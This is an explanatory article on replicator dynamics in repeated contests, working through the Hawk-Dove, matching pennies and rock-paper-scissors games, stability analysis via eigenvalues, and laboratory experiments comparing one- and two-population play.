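# Replicator dynamics in repeated contests: cycles, long-lasting mixtures and the collapse of coalitions

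## Contests, mixed equilibria and the replicator equation

A contest is a game in which players spend effort or resources, or take risks, to win a prize or a share of one. The book chapter *An Introduction to Contests* lists political competition, litigation, wars, lobbying, sport and patent races as examples. In all of them, the contestants' efforts determine either their chances of winning or their shares of the prize. Animals that fight over a mate or a territory are in a contest too. Biologists founded evolutionary game theory to explain such fights. It studies how strategies spread and disappear in a population whose members keep playing the same game.

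Replicator dynamics is the most widely used model in evolutionary game theory. It tracks the share of a population using each strategy. A strategy's share grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when it is below. Equilibrium analysis finds states in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The replicator equation shows whether a population that starts elsewhere would reach such a state, and whether it would return after a disturbance. The answer is often not obvious for contests with a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose their strategies at random.

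### Why a mixed equilibrium needs a further explanation

A pure strategy is a single course of action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing theirs alone.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, pose a problem about an army with a single plane, which can strike one of three targets, and an enemy with a single anti-aircraft gun. If the plane always attacks the most valuable target, the enemy should put the gun there, but then the plane does better attacking another target, and the enemy should move the gun. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, so both sides have to randomise. Contest theorists still rely on such solutions. In an all-pay contest, losers bear the cost of their effort just as winners do. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*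 (2026) follows the earlier literature in looking for an equilibrium of such a contest in which all contestants draw their spending from the same probability distribution.

In a mixed equilibrium, every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to what the others do. A mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average of the payoffs to its components, so if one component did worse than another, the player could gain by moving probability from the worse to the better. All the strategies in use therefore earn the same, and the player is indifferent between all mixtures of them. Once the gunners defend the targets in the equilibrium proportions, the attacker loses nothing by changing its own proportions. The attacker's equilibrium proportions are determined only by the need to keep the gunners indifferent, which gives the attacker no motive to stick to them.

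John Nash suggested a different reading, described in *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability* (2011), in which a mixed equilibrium is the average play of a population whose members meet at random. No player has to randomise, because an equilibrium probability of 30 per cent means that 30 per cent of the players use that strategy. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this works only if one also specifies the evolutionary forces that rule out other steady states. Equal payoffs explain why nobody switches strategy while the shares are exactly right, but not what happens when an accident pushes them slightly off. Taylor and Jonker started from the same point in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics* (1978), reasoning that something will almost surely disturb a real population, so an equilibrium is of interest only if the population returns to it.

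### The Hawk-Dove game

The standard example comes from the puzzle of why animals hold back in fights. Snakes wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer clash antlers but do not attack an opponent that exposes its unprotected side. The accepted explanation used to be that restraint is good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, looked for an explanation based on individual advantage. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including "Hawk", an all-out fighter, and "Mouse", which retreats from danger. Later authors reduced the model to two strategies and renamed the Mouse "Dove".

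Two players meet over a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which costs C. A Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured. Two Doves share the prize. The interesting case is C > V, where the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize. Otherwise, a Hawk does at least as well as a Dove against either opponent.

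Let x be the share of Hawks in a large population that pairs off at random. A player then meets a Hawk with probability x and a Dove with probability 1 − x, so that

- a Hawk earns x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V on average;
- a Dove earns (1 − x)V/2.

Hawk's payoff minus Dove's simplifies to (V − Cx)/2, which is zero at the game's mixed equilibrium, x = V/C. This is the only symmetric equilibrium, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes it as the only equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for one player to act as Hawk and the other as Dove, but the players need some way to tell their roles apart, as they have when they come from two separate populations.

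Now let the shares move. Under the replicator rule, the Hawks' share grows at a rate equal to their payoff minus the population average. The average is itself a blend of the two payoffs, with weights x and 1 − x, so the Hawks' excess over it is (1 − x) times the difference between Hawk and Dove. Writing x′ for the rate of change of x gives

x′ = x(1 − x)(V − Cx)/2.

The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either type is rare, and the sign of V − Cx alone determines the direction. The share of Hawks rises when x is below V/C, because Hawks meet Doves often enough to do better than them, and falls when x is above V/C, because Hawks meet each other too often.

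With V = 2 and C = 4 the equation becomes x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x), and the equilibrium share is 0.5. It has an exact solution for a population that starts with 20 per cent Hawks:

| Time | Share of Hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Rate of change x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.293 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.040 |
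| 5 | 0.469 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

The share of Hawks rises towards 0.5, slowing as the payoff gap closes, and never quite reaches it. A share that starts above 0.5 falls towards the same point. The textbook chapter *Replicator Dynamics* works through the same equation from starting shares of 0.4 and 0.6, which move to about 0.44 and 0.56 after one unit of time. Its payoffs are all one unit higher than those here, but this doesn't change the equation because subtracting the average payoff cancels the extra unit.

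The average payoff falls from 0.92 at the start to 0.50 at the rest point, and nobody ends up better off. A population of only Doves would average 1. Under the replicator equation, a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average, and in a contest its spread can lower everyone's payoff.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price had a test for persistence before anyone had written down the replicator equation for games. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that, once common, does better than any rare alternative. In exact terms, a strategy S is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy M:

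1. Against S, M earns no more than S does.
2. If M earns exactly as much as S against S, then S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

The first condition only restates that S is a Nash equilibrium. At a mixed equilibrium, stability depends entirely on the second condition, because the rival strategies by construction do as well against S as S does against itself. When a few mutants appear, whether they spread depends on how each type fares in its occasional meetings with a mutant.

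In Hawk-Dove, suppose S plays Hawk with probability V/C and M plays Hawk with some other probability w. Against M, S earns (C/2)(V/C − w)² more than M does. This is positive whenever w differs from V/C, so S is an ESS. With V = 2 and C = 4, for example, S is an even mixture of Hawk and Dove. Against a pure Hawk mutant, S loses 0.5 on average, while another Hawk loses 1. Against a pure Dove mutant, S earns 1.5 on average, while another Dove earns 1.

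Maynard Smith (1974) explained in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that a mixed ESS can exist in two forms. In the first, each animal always behaves the same way, and the types occur in the right proportions. In the second, all the animals are alike, and each varies its behaviour at random from contest to contest. The Hawk-Dove equation above describes the first form.

The ESS test has the advantage of needing no assumption about how payoffs turn into growth, but for the same reason it does not show the path a disturbed population would follow. Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from certain borderline cases, a population near an ESS returns to it under the continuous replicator equation. The converse also holds with two strategies, but with three or more a population may settle on a mixture that is not an ESS.

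### The general equation, in continuous and discrete time

Taylor and Jonker's derivation needs little more than arithmetic. Suppose that nᵢ players use strategy i and that their number grows at the rate fᵢ, the strategy's current payoff. The whole population then grows at the average rate f̄. A share is a number divided by a total, so its proportional growth rate is the difference between the two rates:

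xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

This is the replicator equation, with one line for each strategy. The population size has dropped out, leaving only the shares.

Some populations change in steps, for instance insects with one generation a year. The discrete rule multiplies each share by its strategy's payoff and divides by the average payoff. As it stands, the rule makes sense only for positive payoffs. In the example with V = 2 and C = 4, two Hawks earn −1 each, and in a population with 90 per cent Hawks the bare rule produces a next share of about 1.02, which is impossible. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, therefore add a constant c, a background payoff that everyone receives whatever happens in the contest:

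next xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ + c)/(f̄ + c).

Such a bonus has no effect in the continuous equation, but under the discrete rule a larger bonus makes each step smaller. From 20 per cent Hawks, the next generation has 23.3 per cent if c = 2 and only 20.5 per cent if c = 20. With small steps, the population follows almost the same path as in the continuous equation. Large steps can overshoot, so Taylor and Jonker's result does not carry over to the discrete rule, and a population can move away from an ESS.

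Both forms rest on the same assumptions about the population.

Strategies pass from player to player unchanged. In Taylor and Jonker's model, each offspring inherits the strategy of a single parent. Imitation can lead to the same continuous equation. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe players who occasionally observe another player at random and, if that player is earning more, copy their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The discrete rule can also describe either generations or rounds of copying, provided that each strategy's new share is proportional to its old share times its payoff.

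The population is very large and its members meet at random. In a small population, the shares would fluctuate by chance, and Hawks and Doves would face different mixes of opponents because nobody can be their own opponent. In a group of ten with five Hawks, for example, a Hawk has four Hawks among its nine possible opponents, while a Dove has five. With V = 2 and C = 4, the average payoff is 0.67 for Hawks and 0.44 for Doves, even though the shares are those of the equilibrium. According to *Finite-Population "Mass-Action" and Evolutionary Stability*, some mixed equilibria have no counterpart in finite populations.

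Neither equation includes mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, however well it would do. A population of Doves remains all Doves for ever, even though a single Hawk would thrive in it. Modellers who want new strategies to appear have to add a mutation term, such as a fixed chance that a Hawk's offspring is a Dove.

The replicator equation also assumes that only the payoffs from the game make one strategy grow faster than another, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*. If the users of a strategy also breed faster for reasons unrelated to the contest, that strategy may survive where the equation predicts extinction. This problem matters most in biology, when researchers apply the equation to microbes or tumour cells whose basic growth rates differ. It matters less in a model of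 people copying one another, because a higher birth rate does not by itself make a strategy more attractive.

### What "stable" means

A rest point is a state in which no strategy's share changes. Every mixed equilibrium of a single population is a rest point, and so is every population with only one strategy. Rest points differ in how the shares change near them.

A state is *asymptotically stable* if the population returns to it after any small disturbance. If the Hawk-Dove population is drawn as a dot on a line from 0 to 1, the dot moves towards 0.5 from either side, so 0.5 is asymptotically stable. With three strategies, the dot moves inside a triangle, and paths near an asymptotically stable state either run straight into it or spiral inwards.

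A state is *neutrally stable* if small disturbances neither grow nor die away. Typically, nested closed loops surround the rest point. A disturbance moves the population to another loop, which it follows until the next disturbance. Rock-paper-scissors behaves this way under the continuous equation when a win raises a player's payoff by exactly as much as a loss lowers it.

A state is *unstable* if paths that start arbitrarily close to it can move away. The two ends of the Hawk-Dove line are unstable because a few Hawks among Doves multiply, and so do a few Doves among Hawks. Mixed equilibria can be unstable too. Suppose that two players each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and nothing if they choose different sides. When half the population drives on each side, both choices earn 0.5 and everyone is indifferent, as in Hawk-Dove. But the replicator equation for this game is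 x′ = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), the Hawk-Dove equation with its sign reversed, so any majority for one side grows until everyone has joined it. Two games can therefore have the same mixed equilibrium, with everyone indifferent, even though the population returns to it in only one of them.

The word "stable" has different meanings in the literature. Taylor and Jonker write "stable" where most later authors write "asymptotically stable". Hofbauer and Sigmund use "stable" more broadly, to include states that are only neutrally stable. *Replicator Dynamics* uses "stable population" for any rest point, including the all-Dove population, which a few Hawks can invade.

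### Two meanings of "repeated contest"

So far, players have repeated a contest by meeting a new opponent under the same rules. Maynard Smith and Price assumed that their animals had no memory of earlier fights, whether with the same opponent or with others. Results still affect later rounds, because a successful strategy gains users. But V and C stay the same, and a Hawk that has just won is in no better position than one that has just lost. The current shares are therefore enough to work out everyone's payoffs, so a single equation in x can describe the whole population.

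"Repeated" can also refer to a chain of contests in which the result of one affects the next. A stag that wins a good territory eats better and is stronger in the next fight, and a firm that wins a patent race has more money for the next one. Maynard Smith named the effects of previous contests with the same opponent among the most important complications that his models left out. With such effects, two Hawks with different histories can have different expected payoffs from the same fight, so the model must track who holds the advantage as well as the share of Hawks.

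## Choosing who meets whom and how strategies spread

Even when every fight starts afresh, whether the Hawk-Dove mixture lasts depends on who meets whom and how players change strategy, as well as on the payoffs. In the one-population equation, anybody can meet anybody and strategies spread by the replicator rule. Splitting the players into two populations makes the Hawk-Dove mixture unstable. Replacing the replicator rule affects Hawk-Dove less but changes the outcome of other contests.

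### One population or two

Suppose that owners of territories fight only intruders, and intruders fight only owners. Let x be the share of Hawks among the owners and y their share among the intruders. An owner's payoff now depends on how intruders behave and not on how other owners behave, so the replicator equations are

x′ = x(1 − x)(V − Cy)/2

y′ = y(1 − y)(V − Cx)/2.

With V = 2 and C = 4, the mixed equilibrium is still at 0.5 in both populations. To see whether the shares return to it, write x = 0.5 + a and y = 0.5 + b, where a and b are small. Then x(1 − x) is close to 0.25 and V − Cy equals −4b, so the equations reduce to

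a′ = −0.5b and b′ = −0.5a.

Adding the two equations gives (a + b)′ = −0.5(a + b), and subtracting them gives (a − b)′ = +0.5(a − b). −0.5 and +0.5 are the system's eigenvalues, the rates at which deviations in particular directions shrink or grow. If both populations have a few Hawks too many, the excess dies away, but if one has too many and the other too few, the gap widens. This kind of rest point is called a saddle and is unstable. In a single population the same calculation gives a′ = −0.5a, so the only eigenvalue is −0.5 and every small deviation dies away.

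In one population, extra Hawks run into each other and lower their own payoff. Extra Hawks among the owners lower the payoff of Hawks among the intruders instead. Intruders then turn to Dove, which makes Hawk still more profitable for owners. The exact solution from a start of 51 and 49 per cent Hawks shows how slowly this begins:

| Time | Hawks among owners | Hawks among intruders | Owners' average payoff | Intruders' average payoff |
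|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.473 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.573 | 0.427 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.686 | 0.314 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.869 | 0.131 | 1.51 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.974 | 0.026 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The owners end up taking every prize, and the intruders get nothing. Since Hawks no longer meet, nobody is injured, and the average payoff across both populations doubles from 0.5 to 1. If the intruders had started with slightly more Hawks, they would have taken every prize instead. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the same two outcomes for the Owner-Intruder game.

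A two-population model can describe a single species. An animal may own a territory today and intrude on another tomorrow, and if it can behave differently in the two roles, the roles can be modeled as separate populations. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that no mixed equilibrium of such a game can be an ESS.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins 1 from the opponent if the sides agree and pays 1 if they differ. At the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. The game is a bare version of the contest between the plane and the anti-aircraft gun, with two equally valuable targets. If x is the share of matchers showing heads and y the share of their opponents doing so, then

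x′ = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

y′ = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Near the equilibrium these equations become a′ = b and b′ = −a. The eigenvalues, i and −i, have no real part, so the linear system rotates without growth or decay and the rest point is a centre. A linear approximation cannot rule out a very slow spiral, but here the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along every path, so the paths are closed loops and the mixture is neutrally stable. If 80 per cent of matchers and 50 per cent of opponents show heads, the opponents move to tails, the matchers follow them, the opponents move back to heads, and in time the shares return to exactly 80 and 50 per cent.

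### Why two populations cannot settle on a mixture

The saddle and the centre have a common cause. Divide both Hawk-Dove equations by x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This changes how fast the point (x, y) moves but not the path it follows, because the divisor is positive and the same for both. What remains is

x′ = (V − Cy)/(2y(1 − y))

y′ = (V − Cx)/(2x(1 − x)).

The sideways speed now depends only on y, and the vertical speed only on x. In the square of possible states, points at the same height move sideways at the same speed, so the sideways motion can skew a small patch of starting points but cannot change its area. The same is true of the vertical motion, so the patch keeps its area, whereas a patch around an asymptotically stable point would have to shrink to nothing.

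The argument works for any game between two populations whose members play only against the other side. With more strategies, it uses volume instead of area. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that under the two-population replicator equation, a rest point is asymptotically stable only if each side's strategy is its single best reply to the other's. A mixed equilibrium is never asymptotically stable, because several strategies are equally good replies there. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) notes that when each side has two strategies, an interior rest point can only be a saddle or a centre. The result does not apply to a single population, because there a strategy's advantage depends on its own share.

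Any small force left out of the model can turn the closed loops around a centre into spirals. Zhang, Cressman and Tao (2010), in *Cooperation and Stability through Periodic Impulses*, studied this in the Battle of the Sexes, a biological relative of matching pennies. Males are faithful or philander, and females are coy or "fast", meaning they mate without a long courtship. Fast females do better when males are faithful, philanderers do better when females are fast, coy females do better when males philander, and faithful males do better when females are coy. The replicator equation gives closed loops, although Maynard Smith wrote that he could offer no evidence that such cycles occur. Zhang and colleagues added a burst of deaths at the end of each season, at rates that differ between strategies. In their numerical example, weak bursts brought the shares to within 0.015 of the mixed equilibrium,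 while strong bursts left a single strategy in each sex.

### The Hawk-Dove experiment

The contrast between one population and two is easy to test, because an experimenter can change who meets whom without changing the payoffs. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran this test with students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. They held eight sessions, seven with 12 players and one with 10. They used Hawk-Dove payoffs with V = 12 and C = 18, plus 3 points for everyone. Two Hawks earned 0 each, two Doves earned 9 each, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk earned 15 and the Dove earned 3. The mixed equilibrium has two-thirds Hawks and gives everyone 5.

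Each session had twenty periods of 120 seconds. A computer gave each player a random starting strategy. Players could then switch whenever they liked, and they earned points continuously. In ten of the periods, each player's payoff was the average from playing everyone else in the room. In the other ten, it was the average from playing everyone in the other half of the group. Half the sessions began with one arrangement and half with the other. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the players never learned which was in force, and the display looked the same under both.

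The table compares the theoretical values with the researchers' estimates for the last second of a period. Efficiency is the total payoff as a percentage of the highest possible total. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is zero when everyone earns the same.

| | One population, theory | One population, observed | Two populations, theory | Two populations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
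| Hawks overall | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawks between the halves | 21 points | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Efficiency | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

With one population, play reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed near it. The 21-point gap between two groups of six is what chance alone produces. With two populations, the same people moved towards the unequal equilibrium, although it left half of them with a fifth of what the others earned. They did not fully reach it in two minutes. On average, one player in the Hawkish half and between one and two in the Dovish half were still not playing their half's equilibrium strategy.

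The players also tended to specialise, with some playing mostly Hawk and others mostly Dove, which fits Nash's interpretation of a mixed equilibrium as the make-up of a population. In the one-population periods, only about 60 per cent of players were using the better-paid strategy at any moment. The others lost little, because the two strategies paid almost the same.

Earlier experiments had given the theory less support. In two-population Hawk-Dove games of 10 to 16 rounds, Daniel Friedman had found play within one player of a pure equilibrium in only 14 per cent of cases. Given the slow start in the owner-intruder table, one reason may be that a short run near a saddle can look much like a stable mixture.

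### Between one population and two

Many contestants face opponents from both their own population and another. A trader may bargain with people from the same village and with visitors, and a predator may compete with its own species and with others. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, modelled this with a number κ between 0 and 1, the weight of encounters with the other population. In the equation for x′, (1 − κ)x + κy replaces y. In the model, players use the same strategy against everyone, either because they cannot tell the groups apart or cannot easily switch.

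With V = 2 and C = 4, deviations shared by both populations still shrink at rate 0.5, while the gap between the populations grows at rate κ − 0.5. The mixture is therefore stable when fewer than half of encounters are with outsiders. Above one half, one population becomes all Hawk and the other all Dove. When C is not exactly twice V, one population uses a single strategy and the other remains mixed over an intermediate range of κ.

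Benndorf and colleagues tested the model in Düsseldorf with 144 players, in six sessions of two groups of 12. They used the Santa Cruz payoffs, for which the intermediate range runs from κ = 1/2 to κ = 2/3, and ran each treatment for 210 seconds. With κ at 0, 0.2 or 0.4, the gap between the groups in the last minute never exceeded 13 points. With κ = 1 it averaged 93 points, well above the Santa Cruz figure. With κ = 0.8 it was between 70 and 95 points in five sessions and 45 in the sixth. The model fit worst at κ = 0.6, where the predicted gap was 83 points. Three sessions produced gaps of 31, 37 and 65 points, and the other three stayed close to the mixture, with gaps of about 15.

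Speed may explain part of this. Just above κ = 0.5 the mixture is unstable, but the eigenvalue that drives the populations apart is small, so they separate slowly. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later ran 48 variants of coupled two-strategy games and found something similar at stable states, where play settled further from the predicted point when the eigenvalues were small. The size of an eigenvalue therefore matters as well as its sign when comparing a model with real behaviour.

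### Copying, best responses and noise

The replicator equation describes players who inherit or copy strategies. People can also work out what would pay best. Under *best-response dynamics*, a small fraction of players reconsider at each moment, and each of them adopts the strategy with the highest current payoff. For Hawk-Dove this gives x′ = B − x, where B is 1 if Hawk pays better and 0 if Dove does. Under *logit dynamics*, those who reconsider make mistakes, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The number B gives way to the probability

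1/(1 + e^(−D/η)),

where D is Hawk's payoff minus Dove's and η is the level of noise. When η is close to zero, players nearly always choose the better strategy; when it is very large, they might as well toss a coin. Under both rules a player can take up a strategy that nobody is using, so an all-Dove population discovers Hawk at once.

The outcomes for V = 2 and C = 4, and for matching pennies, are:

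| | Replicator | Best response | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk-Dove, one population | approaches the mixture | reaches the mixture and stops | approaches the mixture |
| Hawk-Dove, two populations | one side all Hawk, the other all Dove | the same | sides separate incompletely if η is below 0.5, otherwise both stay mixed |
| Matching pennies | closed loops | spirals into the mixture | spirals into the mixture |

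The one-population result is the most robust. Oprea and colleagues point out that it holds for any continuous rule under which the strategy with the higher payoff gains share, because such a rule always moves the share of Hawks towards V/C. But noise can shift the resting point. With the Santa Cruz payoffs and η = 2, the logit rule settles at 59 per cent Hawks instead of 67. *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game* (Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez, 2017) found such a shortfall of Hawks in the Düsseldorf data, but the Santa Cruz players showed none, so the evidence is divided.

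With two populations, any rule that favours the better-paid strategy also leads one population to become Hawks and the other Doves, but which one becomes Hawks, and so wins, can depend on the rule. Under the replicator equation, the population that starts with more Hawks wins, however small its lead. Other rules guarantee this only if one population starts above the equilibrium share of Hawks and the other below it. Oprea and colleagues could compare the two predictions because each period began from random strategies. When the populations started clearly on opposite sides of the equilibrium share, two-thirds, the previous period's winner won again in 17 of 19 cases if the start favoured it, but in only 9 of 20 if the start favoured the other population. When both started above or both below two-thirds, the previous winner usually won again whichever population had the lead. The numbers are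 small, but they do not support the replicator equation's prediction that any lead is enough, and the players evidently remembered their earlier roles.

Noise has a stronger effect here than in one population. Under the logit rule, the gap between the sides grows at rate 1/(2η) − 1 near the two-population mixture. With η = 0.4 the sides separate only as far as 86 and 14 per cent Hawks, and when η is above 0.5 they do not separate. For partly coupled populations, the same calculation shows that noise raises the tipping point from κ = 0.5 to 0.5 + η. This is a second possible explanation for the three Düsseldorf sessions that stayed mixed at κ = 0.6.

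In matching pennies, rules that favour the strategy with the higher payoff all move the shares in the same direction around the mixture. Depending on the rule, the shares may spiral inwards, repeat the same loop or spiral outwards. Under best-response dynamics, the distance |2x − 1| + |2y − 1| from the mixture shrinks by 63 per cent in each unit of time. Under logit dynamics, the eigenvalues are −1 ± i/η. Their real part is negative, so any amount of noise makes the shares spiral inwards. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the mixture also becomes stable under imitation if each imitator observes two or more other players instead of one. Two-population contests thus preserve volume under the replicator equation but not under every rule.

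Stephenson (2017) tested two versions of matching pennies in *Adaptive Behavior in Continuous Time*. In each of four sessions, ten attackers chose which of two targets to attack and ten defenders chose which to defend, over eight periods of 40 seconds. In two sessions, players earned money only by outguessing the other side. In the other two, almost half of the money at stake came from making the same choice as others on their own side. Both versions have the same equilibrium, in which each side splits evenly between the targets. Without the reward for conformity, play circled inwards and stayed near the equilibrium, at an average distance of 0.07, while with the reward it kept circling at an average distance of 0.23.

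The inward spiral is evidence against the replicator equation as a description of these players, who could see each option's current payoff on screen. They did not follow exact best responses either, since they often switched to the option with the lower payoff. Their rate of switching rose smoothly with the difference in payoff, as it does under the logit rule. The persistent cycles, however, do not depend on a particular rule. When conformity is rewarded, a strategy's advantage rises with its own share, which makes the mixture unstable under the replicator equation, under best responses and under logit dynamics with little noise.

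No rule removes cycles from every contest. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a proof about rules that always move the population towards a better reply and vary continuously with the payoffs. For each such rule, some games have a single, fully mixed equilibrium that the population fails to approach from some starting points. These games may differ from one rule to another.

### Animals, firms and learning algorithms

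For animals, the replicator equation is the natural first choice because strategies are inherited. Strictly, it requires offspring to copy a single parent, which is true only of very simple organisms. When two parents contribute genes, the equation for strategies no longer holds exactly. But Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in contests with two or three strategies, if a single gene controls behaviour and the available variants can produce an evolutionarily stable mixture, average behaviour still returns to that mixture after a small disturbance. It is usually harder to decide whether the animals recognise roles. Hawk-Dove contestants need a two-population model if they can tell owner from intruder, even within one species, and a one-population model otherwise.

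For firms, the choice of learning rule depends on what they can observe. A firm that sees a rival's profits and copies its methods with a probability proportional to the difference in profits follows the replicator equation. A firm that can estimate the return on methods nobody has tried is closer to the logit rule. In all-pay auctions, Stephenson found that noisy optimisation fitted the bids better than imitation. Suppliers learn from other suppliers but bargain with customers, so modelling them requires two populations. A management structure or bonus scheme is an intermediate case because, as Benndorf and colleagues note, a firm cannot change it to suit whom it is dealing with.

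For learning algorithms, x and y become the probabilities with which two programs choose a strategy, and the programmer specifies the update rule. A program that multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential function of its latest payoff follows the replicator equation when its steps are small. Fictitious play, in which each program best-responds to the average of its opponent's past moves, corresponds to best-response dynamics on a different time scale, so it converges in matching pennies, where the exponential rule cycles. The number of populations depends on how the programs are trained. If one program plays Hawk-Dove against itself, with the same probabilities on both sides, x and y stay equal and the one-population equation applies. Two separately trained copies of the exponential rule will rarely start with exactly equal probabilities, and the difference grows until one almost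 always fights and the other almost always gives way.

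## Testing whether a mixed equilibrium is stable

Hawk-Dove and matching pennies give each player only two strategies. With three or more strategies in one population, the shares can circle an equilibrium, and it is hard to tell from the payoffs whether the circles shrink. The first of the test's four steps finds the equilibrium, the next two examine small disturbances, and the last covers large ones.

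The example is rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner earns a, the loser earns −b and a draw is worth nothing. Both a and b are positive, but they need not be equal. The payoffs to the player in the left-hand column are:

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −b | a |
| **Paper** | a | 0 | −b |
| **Scissors** | −b | a | 0 |

We call this table of payoffs A and write x for the list of shares (x₁, x₂, x₃) of Rock, Paper and Scissors. Ax is the list of the three strategies' average payoffs. A dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, so x·Ax is the average payoff in the whole population.

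### Step 1: Equate the payoffs

All strategies in use at a mixed equilibrium earn the same, so the equilibrium shares solve

−bx₂ + ax₃ = ax₁ − bx₃ = −bx₁ + ax₂,

together with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 1. The solution is one third each, whatever a and b are, and everyone then earns (a − b)/3.

Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, give a method for finding the equilibrium shares of any number of strategies. They subtract from each row of the payoff table the row below it, and replace the last row with ones. The cofactors of the last row (the signed determinants left after deleting that row and one column) are proportional to the equilibrium shares. For example, a lopsided rock-paper-scissors game with the rows (0, −3, 4), (6, 0, −4) and (−2, 3, 0) has cofactors of 36, 40 and 42, so the shares are 30.5, 33.9 and 35.6 per cent. If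 the cofactors had different signs, no equilibrium would contain all three strategies, and every path would approach the boundary, where at least one strategy is missing.

Some equilibria leave strategies unused. Restricting the same equations to the strategies in use gives these equilibria, but the unused strategies need a separate check. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, an unused strategy's payoff minus the population average is the rate at which it would grow if a few players adopted it. *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity* (2026) likewise separates the linearised equations into movements among the strategies in use and invasions by unused ones, and a stable equilibrium has to withstand both.

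A test that leaves out a strategy can therefore give the wrong answer. With a = 2 and b = 1, the rock-paper-scissors mixture earns 1/3 and, as the later steps show, is stable. Suppose players can also stay out of the contest for a guaranteed payoff of 0.5, and the other three strategies earn nothing against someone who stays out. When staying out is rare, it grows at a rate of 0.5 − 1/3 = 1/6. If 1 per cent of players initially stay out and the rest are evenly divided among the other three strategies, half the population stays out after 22 units of time, and eventually almost everyone does.

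The check on unused strategies can show that an equilibrium is unstable, but it does not prove stability when an unused strategy earns exactly as much as those in the mixture. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, suppose we add a strategy that plays Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, with each role equally likely. Against the even mixture of Hawks and Doves it earns 0.5, as they do, so its growth rate when rare is zero. But two players using the new strategy never injure each other and earn 1 on average. If s is its share and Hawks and Doves remain equally common, it earns 0.5 + 0.5s while they still earn 0.5. It grows from 1 per cent to half the population in about 205 units of time, and then takes over.

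### Step 2: Linearise and read the eigenvalues

Write x = x* + d, where x* is the equilibrium and d a small disturbance. The entries of d add up to zero because one strategy's gain in share is another's loss. Dropping every term that contains a product of two entries of d leaves

dᵢ′ = xᵢ*[(Ad)ᵢ − x*·Ad].

In rock-paper-scissors, the last term is zero because every column of A has the same sum. Replacing d₃ with −d₁ − d₂ then gives two equations:

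d₁′ = [−ad₁ − (a + b)d₂]/3

d₂′ = [(a + b)d₁ + bd₂]/3.

The eigenvalues of this pair are

(b − a)/6 ± i√3(a + b)/6.

The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether a deviation grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. One full rotation takes 2π divided by the absolute value of the imaginary part.

| a, b | Eigenvalues | Time for one turn | Size of a small deviation after one turn | Path |
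|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | −0.167 ± 0.866i | 7.3 | 30% of its original size | spirals in |
| 1, 1 | ±0.577i | 10.9 | unchanged in the linear equations | closed loop |
| 1, 2 | 0.167 ± 0.866i | 7.3 | 335% of its original size | spirals out to the boundary |

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, and unstable if any has a positive real part. If the largest real part is zero, stability depends on the terms left out of the linear equations. For example, z′ = −z³ and z′ = z³ both have eigenvalue zero at z = 0, but z returns to zero in the first and moves away in the second. The closed loops in the table for a = b = 1 therefore need a separate argument. In this case, the three payoffs add up to zero and the population average is zero, so the growth rates of the three shares also add up to zero. The product x₁x₂x₃ is therefore constant, which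 keeps each path on a loop around the centre.

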